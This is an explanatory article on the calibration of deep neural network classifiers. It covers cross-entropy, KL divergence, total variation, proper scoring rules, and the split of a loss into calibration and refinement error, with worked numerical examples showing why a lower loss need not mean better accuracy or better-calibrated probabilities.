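# Calibration of deep neural networks, and why a lower loss need not mean better accuracy or better probabilities

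## Background: losses, accuracy and calibration

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might identify the object in a photograph, label an email as spam or not spam, or predict the next word of an unfinished sentence. A deep neural network does this by passing the input through many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it normally returns a probability for every class along with its answer. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the classes turn out to be correct. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct.

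The idea comes from weather forecasting and is much older than neural networks. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their probability and shows how often it rained in each group. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. Interest among machine learning researchers surged after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate image classifiers of the day were poorly calibrated, although simpler networks had looked well calibrated in 2005. They also found that a network's accuracy could keep improving while its loss on unseen data got worse. Training works by reducing the loss, but this finding means that a loss curve can mislead anyone who uses it to judge how good a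 network is.

### From an image to a confidence

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. For example, a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Stanford lecture). The network turns this array into one raw score, or logit, per class.

A small worked case appears in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook. An image goes in, and out come logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. These are not yet probabilities: they sum to 3.5, and nothing stops a logit from being negative. The softmax function repairs both faults by exponentiating each logit z(k) and dividing by the total:

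q(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here chicken, and the confidence is that probability, 0.69.

Doubling all three logits keeps the classes in the same order, so the answer is still chicken, but its probability rises to 0.90. A network can therefore become much more confident on every image in a dataset without changing any of its answers.

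### Training, validation and test data

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a set of labelled examples, the training data. A good score on these examples is only weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* describes a program that memorises every training image and looks up its label. It would get all of those images right but could only guess at new ones.

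Practitioners therefore keep other examples out of training. They use the validation data to make choices, such as how large a network to train or which checkpoint (a saved state of the network) to keep, and the test data to measure the final network. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a researcher who wants a validation set usually takes it from the 50,000. Li and colleagues tell their students to run on the test set once, at the very end. When someone picks the best of twenty networks on a dataset, the choice partly reflects luck, so the winner's score on that dataset tends to be too high.

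Accuracy is the fraction of examples on which the predicted class ŷ matches the correct class y:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

where the indicator 1(·) is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The error rate is one minus this. Even on clean test data it is only an estimate. In the worst case, when the true error rate is near one half, Dive into Deep Learning works out that 2,500 examples bring one standard deviation of the estimate down to a percentage point, and that it takes 10,000 to fit two standard deviations into the same margin.

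### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and total variation

Accuracy makes a poor training target. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves every predicted class where it was, so accuracy does not move and an optimiser has no slope to follow. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, averaged over the examples:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ)

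It is also called negative log-likelihood or log loss, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. If the image above shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37 nats. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3. The slides of Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) note that an untrained ten-class network also starts with roughly this loss, because it gives all classes about the same probability and ln 10 is about 2.3. The loss is never below zero, and it goes to infinity as the probability on the correct class goes to zero.

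The name comes from information theory, where the cross-entropy compares two whole distributions. Write p for the distribution that is true and q for the one the model predicts. Then:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ p(k) ln q(k)

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

Here H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k) is the entropy of p, the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows p exactly. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the extra expected log loss from predicting q when p is true. McGill's course notes, *Information Theory*, describe it equivalently as the extra information needed to encode outcomes from p with a code built for q. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ.

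With a single correct label the two quantities coincide. Treat the label "chicken" as a distribution p that puts probability 1 on chicken and 0 on the other classes. Nothing about it is uncertain, so its entropy is zero. In the sum for the KL divergence the terms for cat and dog drop out, because p(k) is zero there, and one term is left:

KL(p‖q) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.69) = −ln 0.69 = 0.37

On ordinary labelled data, where each example has a single class label, the cross-entropy equals the average KL divergence from the labels to the predictions, so a training run that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount.

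The equality is about labels, though, and a label names a single class even when the image leaves the class uncertain. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a photo too blurred to show what the garment is, with a 60% chance that it is a shirt and a 40% chance that it is a T-shirt. A model that predicts exactly (0.6, 0.4) has a KL divergence of zero from the true probabilities, yet over many such photos its average cross-entropy is 0.673, the entropy of a 60/40 split. A model that predicts (0.9, 0.1) averages 0.984, and the difference of 0.311 is its KL divergence from the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. A loss of 0.7 may be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another, and we can't tell which from the loss alone because we don't know the true probabilities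 for real photos.

Total variation distance is a blunter way to compare two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcome. When there is a single correct label, the distance is one minus the predicted probability of the correct class, so the chicken prediction is at distance 0.31 from the label "chicken" and 0.90 from the label "dog". Total variation differs most from KL divergence on confident mistakes. If the probability on the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the total variation distance rises only from 0.990 to 0.999, while the KL divergence rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

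The variational objective (negative ELBO) is the loss of an approximate Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. This loss is the expected data loss plus the KL divergence from that distribution to a prior.

### What calibration means

The most common definition looks only at the predicted class. Write Ŷ for that class, P̂ for the confidence and Y for the correct class. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if

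P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. Given 100 predictions at 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a forecast of 0.7 for a single event. The forecast is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so no outcome can make it exactly right. But if ten events are each forecast at 0.7 and seven of them happen, the forecasts match the observed frequency exactly. Networks seldom produce the same confidence twice, so analysts pool predictions with similar confidence into bins.

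A stricter definition covers the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive the prediction s = (s(1), …, s(K)), every class has to turn up as often as predicted:

P(Y = k | q(X) = s) = s(k) for every class k and every vector s.

Suppose 100 images all receive the prediction (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The first definition requires only that about 80 of them belong to the first class. The second also requires that about 15 belong to the second class and 5 to the third. If 80 belonged to the first class, 5 to the second and 15 to the third, the model would satisfy only the first definition.

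Whether it is enough to check calibration for the top class alone depends on how someone uses the smaller probabilities. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, describe a self-driving car whose classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "no creature". The remaining 0.1 might be on "person" or on "animal". A check of the top class treats these two outputs as the same, but the car might well need to act differently on them.

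An intermediate version, classwise calibration, requires the predicted probabilities for each class to match that class's actual frequencies. A model can pass both this test and the top-class one without its full probability vectors being calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model that makes six predictions equally often, one for each ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Where it predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the actual frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and where it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class gets 0.1 in both cases, and its actual frequency averages 0.1. Similar errors cancel in the rest of the example, so the model passes both weaker tests even though all six predicted vectors are wrong.

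With two classes, all these definitions are equivalent. With many classes, there are rarely enough data to check the full probability vector, and Lane describes the top-class version as the most common. A published claim that an image classifier "is calibrated" usually refers only to this top-class version.

### Calibration without skill

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because the stated probability matches how often it rains, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today because they never change. Any classifier can be calibrated in the same way. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image is calibrated by every definition above and gets 10% of its answers right. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove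 that, in general, always predicting the overall class frequencies yields a calibrated model, and call the result "quite uninformative".

A network can also be accurate without being calibrated. For example, doubling the logits of an accurate, calibrated network doesn't change its accuracy but generally spoils its calibration. Accuracy and calibration are still compatible goals. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, observe that a model that predicted the true probabilities would be calibrated and also as close to the truth as a model can get. Real networks don't achieve this, and they can miss one goal by much more than the other.

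### Ten held-out examples

A small hypothetical case illustrates this problem. Two models classify the same ten held-out examples in a two-class task. Model A gets nine right, each with confidence 0.99, and one wrong with confidence 0.999, leaving a probability of only 0.001 for the true class. Model B has confidence 0.6 in every prediction and gets seven right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
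| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.700 | 0.632 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 0.991 | 0.600 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.091 | 0.100 |

B has the lower loss, but it is twenty percentage points less accurate, and its average confidence is slightly further from its accuracy. Someone choosing the model with the lower validation loss would still choose B.

Almost all of A's loss comes from its one mistake, which adds 6.91 nats, while its nine correct answers add 0.01 each, or 0.09 in all. B's loss is 0.51 for each correct answer and 0.92 for each wrong one, which totals 6.32 over the ten examples. A single probability therefore determines which model has the lower loss. If A had put 0.01 instead of 0.001 on the true class of the tenth example, its average loss would have been 0.47, well below B's 0.63, without any change in its answers.

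The loss may be a reasonable measure here, because A was almost certain of something false. For a user who stakes a lot on near-certain answers, that one error could outweigh B's three hesitant ones, but accuracy counts every error equally.

The calibration figures need more caution than the accuracies. The gap in the table is the difference between average confidence and accuracy over all ten predictions. If we instead separate A's prediction at 0.999 from the nine at 0.99 and average the two groups' gaps, weighted by size, A's figure becomes 0.109 and B has the smaller gap. Ten examples are also far too few to show that B is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model that always reported 0.6 would get seven or more right about 38% of the time.

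## What a small KL divergence or total variation guarantees

The comparison between models A and B used only ten labels, and a different draw of labels could have reversed it. With unlimited data, that element of chance disappears, and a low cross-entropy provably limits how far the predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. It also limits how many avoidable mistakes the model makes, but only loosely. Total variation is harder to use because the version we can compute from labels is lowest for an overconfident model.

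### Proper and strictly proper losses

If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, a badly designed score can pay her to announce something else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if she does best on average by announcing what she believes, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. They treat scores as rewards, while machine learning papers usually reverse the sign. Let ℓ(q, p) be the expected loss of predicting the distribution q when the label comes from p. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define a loss as proper if

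ℓ(p, p) ≤ ℓ(q, p) for every p and q,

and as strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p.

Differentiation shows that cross-entropy is strictly proper. With two classes, write p for the true probability of the first class and q for the predicted one. The expected cross-entropy and its slope are

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

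The denominator is positive, so the loss falls while q is below p, rises once q is above it, and has its only minimum at q = p. With more classes, the predictions must also sum to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative of −Σₖ p(k) ln q(k) + λ(Σₖ q(k) − 1) to zero gives q(k) = p(k)/λ for every class. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so λ = 1 and q = p. The expression is convex, so this point is the minimum.

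Cross-entropy equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy H(p), which is the same for every model. So if one model's population loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, its average KL divergence from the true distribution is also 0.05 nats lower, even though nobody knows either divergence.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is also strictly proper. With two classes, it is (1 − q)² when the first class occurs and q² otherwise. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) does the same calculation for this score and gets a slope of 2(q − p), which again is zero only when q = p.

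Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy, or the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper. If p is 0.7, every q above 0.5 leads to the same answer and the same expected error of 30%, so the true probability is one of many equally good reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, says that accuracy is not proper at all. Brehmer and Gneiting had already objected to blog posts making the same claim in *Properization* (2018), and by the definition above they are right. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because accuracy gives predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

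### Distance to the truth and distance to the label

When there are two classes, the total variation distance between the true and predicted class probabilities is |p − q|, where p is the true probability of one class and q is its predicted probability. The distance is zero only when q = p, which is what we want from a loss. But computing it requires p, which is unknown.

What a programmer can compute is the distance to the observed label, which is one minus the probability on the correct class. Its expected value is

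p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q. If p is above one half the line slopes down all the way to q = 1, and if p is below one half it is lowest at q = 0. For a true probability of 0.7 the figures are:

| Predicted probability | Distance to the truth | Average distance to the label | Expected cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.611 |
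| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.764 |
| 0.99 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 1.389 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | infinite |

Suppose a class occurs 70% of the time and the loss is the total variation distance between the prediction and the observed label. Predicting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30, so lowering this loss makes a model overconfident. Expected cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest at 0.7. Raising the prediction from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the cross-entropy from 0.357 to 0.105 when the class occurs, but increases it from 1.204 to 2.303 in the 30% of cases when it does not.

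The difference arises because the median of a set of labels minimizes the average absolute distance to them, while the mean minimizes the average squared distance. If the labels are coded as 1 or 0 and 70% of them are ones, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.7. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* with simulated predictions for a two-class problem. They plot the expected distance against the reported probability, and the curves for squared distance and KL divergence are lowest at the mean, while those for absolute distance are not.

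With more than two classes, the prediction that minimizes the expected distance to the label can be certain of a class that is probably wrong. The expected distance is 1 − Σₖ p(k)q(k), which is lowest when the prediction puts all its probability on the most likely class. If the true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, predicting them exactly gives an expected distance of 0.655, while predicting the first class with certainty gives 0.600.

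*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* points out that a classifier trained on an improper loss converges to the wrong probability even with infinitely many observations, but that a known, invertible distortion can be undone afterwards. The distortion here is not invertible, because true probabilities of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all lead to the same prediction of 1.

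In general, no loss computed from single labels can rank models by their total variation distance to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery derive this from a result that Robert Nau published in 1985. The Brier score does give this ranking for two classes and a single input, because its excess over the minimum is (p − q)² and the total variation distance is |p − q|. With three classes, the possible distributions form a triangle. An expected loss is an average of the losses for each label, weighted by the true probabilities, so the true distributions for which two given forecasts have the same expected loss form a straight line in that triangle. The distributions equally far from both forecasts in total variation generally form a bent line, so for some true distributions the two measures rank the forecasts differently, whichever loss is used.

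The distance to the label is still a reasonable loss if only the predicted class matters. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, analyse a "sigmoid loss" that, for a two-class network, is exactly twice this distance. They show that reducing this loss to its lowest possible value does the same for the error rate. They call any loss with this property "classification-calibrated", which is misleading here because the resulting probabilities are about as miscalibrated as they can be.

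### From a small divergence to a small error

No model can avoid every mistake when the inputs leave the class uncertain. If one class has a true probability of 0.7 on every input, even a model that always predicts the most likely class is wrong 30% of the time. This lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error, and a model's excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes error.

The excess error has a simple upper bound. On a given input, let a be the class that is truly most probable and b the class that the model predicts. Choosing b instead of a adds p(a) − p(b) to the chance of a mistake. The model predicted b, so q(b) is at least as large as q(a), and adding q(b) − q(a) to the expression cannot make it smaller:

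p(a) − p(b) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)] ≤ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)| = 2 TV(p, q)

The average excess error over inputs is at most twice the average total variation distance between the predicted and true class probabilities. *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) uses the two-class form of this bound to study convolutional networks.

Pinsker's inequality connects this to KL divergence:

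TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, obtains the two-class case from a Taylor expansion. The divergence equals (p − q)² / (2r(1 − r)) for some r between p and q. Since r(1 − r) is never more than one quarter, the divergence is at least 2(p − q)². For more classes, put those where p(k) exceeds q(k) into one group and the rest into another. The grouping leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot raise the KL divergence, so the two-class result carries over. Putting the two bounds together gives

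excess error ≤ 2 TV(p, q) ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

and because the square root is concave, the outer inequality also holds with the average KL divergence over all inputs.

A small total variation distance or KL divergence also limits the gap between the model's confidence and the true probability that its answer is correct. The confidence and the true probability refer to the same event, so they differ by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL/2). *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting misclassified inputs, proves a version of this bound for any number of classes, with a constant four times as large.

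Suppose the average KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The average gap between confidence and the true chance of being right is then at most 0.1, and the excess error is at most 0.2. A model with this divergence might make no avoidable mistakes, or it might be 20 percentage points less accurate than the best possible classifier. Halving the divergence only lowers the bound on excess error to 0.14. The divergence would have to fall to 0.00005 nats to bring the bound down to one percentage point. At 0.5 nats the bound is 1, which every classifier satisfies.

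A better proof would not rescue the bound. Bartlett and colleagues study surrogate losses, the smooth losses that people minimise because minimising the error rate directly is usually computationally intractable. For each loss they construct a function ψ that satisfies

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

for every two-class problem and every model, and they prove that no larger function would do. For cross-entropy their recipe gives ψ(θ) = ln 2 − H((1 + θ)/2), where H is the entropy of a two-way split with that probability. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows an excess error of 0.199, almost exactly the 0.2 from Pinsker's inequality.

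Zhang's general theorem and that of Bartlett and colleagues do give a guarantee in the limit. If the population cross-entropy of a sequence of models converges to its minimum, their error rate converges to the Bayes error. Zhang's *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (2004) establishes conditions for the same conclusion with many classes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) describes the ordinary two-class case as well studied, and it seems settled. Real networks stop short of the limit, and the theorems then still allow an error rate well above the Bayes error.

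### Why accuracy need not follow the loss

An upper bound puts a ceiling on the error, and the error can move freely below it. Take a two-class problem in which the first class has a true probability of 0.6 on every input, and compare two models:

| | Predicts 0.499 | Predicts 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the truth (nats) | 0.0205 | 0.0226 |
| Expected cross-entropy (nats) | 0.6935 | 0.6956 |
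| Error rate | 60% | 40% |
| Excess error | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bound on the excess error | 0.203 | 0.213 |

The model that predicts 0.499 has the lower loss because its probabilities are slightly closer to the truth in KL divergence. But accuracy depends only on which side of one half the prediction falls, and 0.499 is on the wrong side, so the model always picks the less likely class. If training moved a network from 0.7 to 0.499, its population loss would improve and its accuracy would drop by 20 points. Moving from 0.499 to 0.9 would multiply the KL divergence by about 15 but remove all the excess error.

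Such cases need many inputs with true probabilities near one half. Zhang remarks that in many applications these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and Bartlett and colleagues prove a tighter bound for such problems. Suppose that on every input, one of the two classes has a true probability of at least 0.9. If the model picks the other class, it gave the likely class a probability of at most 0.5, so the KL divergence on that input is at least 0.368 nats. If the average divergence is 0.02 nats, this can happen on at most 5.4% of inputs, and the excess error is at most about 4.3 percentage points instead of 20. Clear photographs of everyday objects are probably closer to this case than to the 60/40 one, but we can't check without the true probabilities.

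Cross-entropy can also rank an almost perfect model below a much worse one. In Zhang's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.999. One model assigns heads a probability of 1, and another assigns it 0.1. The first model is within 0.001 of the truth in total variation and predicts the right side almost every time, but its loss becomes infinite at the first tail. There is a 63% chance of seeing a tail within 1,000 tosses, and a 99% chance within 5,000. After that, selecting by likelihood favors the second model. This is an extreme case, because a network with a softmax never outputs an exact zero, and its logits would have to differ by about 2,300 before its average loss exceeded the second model's. But it shows that Pinsker's inequality has no reverse version, since a tiny total variation distance puts no upper limit on the KL divergence.

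### The population and the training sample

All these theorems assume that the loss is an average over the population. Bartlett and colleagues list three sources of error in a trained classifier: the finite sample, the limited set of functions the model can represent, and the use of a surrogate loss instead of the error rate. Their bound covers only the third and assumes the other two are absent, but all three are present in an actual training run.

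With a finite training set, the predictions that minimize cross-entropy can differ from the true probabilities. Consider again a blurred garment that is a shirt with probability 0.6. If the training set held a thousand copies of the photo, about 600 of them labelled "shirt", cross-entropy would be lowest near 0.6. Normally it holds one copy with one label, so the loss on that photo is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1. A network large enough to tell all its training images apart can approach this on every image as its weights keep growing. Cross-entropy is still strictly proper, but it is now minimized by matching the labels in the training set, where every label looks certain.

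A weaker guarantee does hold on any set of examples, including the training set. When a model picks the wrong class, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss. It follows that

error rate ≤ cross-entropy / 0.693

on the same examples. A training loss of 0.001 therefore means that the model gets at least 99.8% of its training examples right. A validation loss of 0.3 guarantees only that no more than 43% of its validation answers are wrong. The KL bound is even less use here, because the entropy of the labels is unknown. All that a loss of 0.3 proves about the average KL divergence is that it is probably not much above 0.3, which would allow an excess error of 0.77.

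The limited set of functions can lead to wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to a single input x. Half the examples belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 both classes are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. It is 0 below that range and 1 above it. An S-shaped curve can't follow those steps. The one with the lowest expected cross-entropy predicts about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5.

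Logistic regression could also have predicted 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be 0.693 nats, compared with about 0.42 for the best S-curve. Minimising a strictly proper loss over the whole population therefore selects the miscalibrated S-curve over the calibrated constant prediction, and the S-curve separates the classes much better.

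## Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

The miscalibrated S-curve can have a lower loss than the calibrated constant because any proper loss is exactly the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and the actual label frequencies given those predictions. Refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known.

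### The derivation

Collect all the inputs in the population that receive the same prediction q, and write c for the actual distribution of labels among them. For example, if a model predicts (0.8, 0.2) for many images and 70% of them belong to the first class, then q = (0.8, 0.2) and c = (0.7, 0.3). The expected cross-entropy within this group is

−Σₖ c(k) ln q(k) = KL(c‖q) + H(c)

This is the earlier identity H(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p), with the group's frequencies c in place of p. Here the two terms are 0.028 and 0.611 nats. Averaging over all groups gives

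expected cross-entropy = E[KL(c‖q)] + E[H(c)]

The first term, the calibration error, is zero exactly when every prediction matches the class frequencies in its group, which is the strict definition of calibration for the whole probability vector. The second term, the refinement error, is zero if no two classes ever share a prediction, and largest when the prediction is independent of the label.

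The Brier score splits in the same way. With two classes, let q and c be the predicted and actual probabilities of the first class, and let y be 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. Within a group,

E[(q − y)²] = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The cross term vanishes because c is the average of y. For the group above, the calibration part is 0.01 and the refinement part is 0.21.

The general argument in Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, takes one more line. The expected loss in a group depends on the labels only through their frequencies, so it equals ℓ(q, c). Adding and subtracting ℓ(c, c) gives

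ℓ(q, c) = [ℓ(q, c) − ℓ(c, c)] + ℓ(c, c)

The bracketed term is the calibration part, and it can't be negative if the loss is proper. The error rate is also proper, so it can be split the same way. Its calibration part is the extra error from choosing a class other than the most common one in the group, so overconfidence in the most common class adds nothing to it.

Meteorologists found the decomposition first. Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into calibration and refinement in 1963, and Allan Murphy published a three-part version ten years later. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended the idea to any proper score with two outcomes in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes. Murphy's version, which Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate in matrix form, is

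expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the loss from always predicting the overall class frequencies, and no model can change it. Resolution is how far a model's refinement error falls below the uncertainty, so higher resolution is better. Reliability is another name for the calibration error, so despite the name, a higher value means a less reliable forecast.

### Four models on two groups

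*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) considers a model that predicts 0.5 for every input in a population with two equally large groups. The true probability of the first class is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The table compares this model with three others.

| Predictions for the two groups | Cross-entropy (nats) | Calibration error | Refinement error | Accuracy |
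|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.409 | 0.084 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.921 | 0.596 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.083 | 1.758 | 0.325 | 10% |

If training moves a network from the first row to the second, its loss falls by 0.284 nats and its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but its calibration gets worse. Learning to distinguish the groups lowers its refinement error by 0.368 nats, while becoming overconfident adds 0.084 nats to the loss. In Murphy's terms, the loss in the second row is 0.693 − 0.368 + 0.084 = 0.409 nats.

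Moving from the third row to the first also lowers the loss, from 0.921 to 0.693, and removes all the calibration error. But accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, because the network no longer distinguishes the groups. Someone who saw only the loss values would think both moves were improvements.

The model in the last row has its answers reversed. It is wrong 90% of the time, but its refinement error is as low as the accurate models' because its predictions still separate the groups perfectly. Refinement error depends on how much the predictions reveal about the labels, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns. Real networks rarely reverse their answers like this, but a low refinement error guarantees good accuracy only after the probabilities are corrected.

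The choice of loss affects how serious the overconfidence looks. For predictions of 0.98 and 0.02, the Brier score is 0.0964, of which 0.0064, or about 7%, is calibration error. For cross-entropy, the share is 21%. As the predictions approach 1 and 0, the calibration error in the Brier score never exceeds 0.01, but in cross-entropy it grows without limit.

One model can have a lower loss but worse accuracy than another even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two classes are equally common. The first model always predicts 0.9 or 0.1. The second predicts 1 or 0 on half the inputs, where it is always right, and 0.75 or 0.25 on the rest. All these probabilities match the actual frequencies. The second model has lower cross-entropy, 0.281 against 0.325, but also lower accuracy, 87.5% against 90%. The first model has the lower Brier score, 0.090 against 0.094.

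Bröcker explains that such a disagreement is impossible when one forecast is sufficient for the other, meaning that someone who sees only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. The sufficient forecast then has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. Neither of the two models above is sufficient for the other, so which one is better refined depends on the score. The same will often be true of two different networks, and the choice between them then depends on which mistakes matter to the user.

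### Grouping loss and irreducible loss

A high refinement error can mean that the task is uncertain or that the model ignores something useful in the input. To separate these causes, write p for the true class probabilities given the full input. Within a group that shares a prediction, p may vary from one input to another, but it averages to c. It follows that

E[H(c)] = E[KL(p‖c)] + E[H(p)]

The first term on the right is the grouping loss, which Meelis Kull and Peter Flach introduced in 2015. It is the loss caused by giving the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The second is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the model predicted p exactly. In the table, the irreducible loss is 0.325 nats for every model. The constant prediction also has 0.368 nats of grouping loss, and the other three models have none.

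Grouping loss can be large in a calibrated model. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to each patient in a group, 60% of whom have cancer. It might be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer, but only 20% of the other half does. The grouping loss among these patients would then be 0.42 nats. No calibration check would detect this loss, because the check only compares 0.6 with the frequency of cancer in the whole group.

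Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a two-class model that is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, but gives the wrong probability for every input. Each prediction falls on the same side of one half as the true probability, so the model always picks the more likely class. It is calibrated because the errors cancel out among inputs given the same predicted probability. These errors don't matter to someone who only needs the class, but they could badly mislead a doctor deciding how urgently to treat a particular patient.

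Measuring the grouping loss directly would require the true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to their features, and compare the label frequencies between regions. If the confidence is 0.7 and two equally large regions have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss under the squared error (q − y)² is at least 0.01. It may be higher, because the comparison misses variation within each region. Pooling inputs whose confidences are similar but not identical inflates the estimate, so they subtract a correction. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, particularly on data unlike the training data.

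The irreducible loss is fixed only for a given kind of input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that richer features can lower it. For instance, if a photograph is too blurred to show whether a garment is a shirt or a T-shirt, more training on it won't settle the question, but a sharper photograph might.

### Calibration error as avoidable loss

Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error has a second, more practical meaning. Take a trained model f and apply a function g to its predictions, replacing each probability vector with another. The function sees only the prediction and never the input. For any proper loss, they show that

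refinement error = min over g of the expected loss of g(f(x))

calibration error = expected loss of f(x) − refinement error

The proof follows from the grouping argument. All the inputs in a group have the same prediction, so g has to give them all the same new one. The expected loss in the group is lowest, at ℓ(c, c), when the new prediction is c, the group's actual frequencies. The calibration error is therefore the loss that the best relabelling would remove. For the model that predicts 0.98 and 0.02, the best relabelling changes these to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the expected loss by 0.084 nats. Ferrer and Ramos had already proposed measuring calibration by how much recalibration lowers the loss, and Berta and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree.

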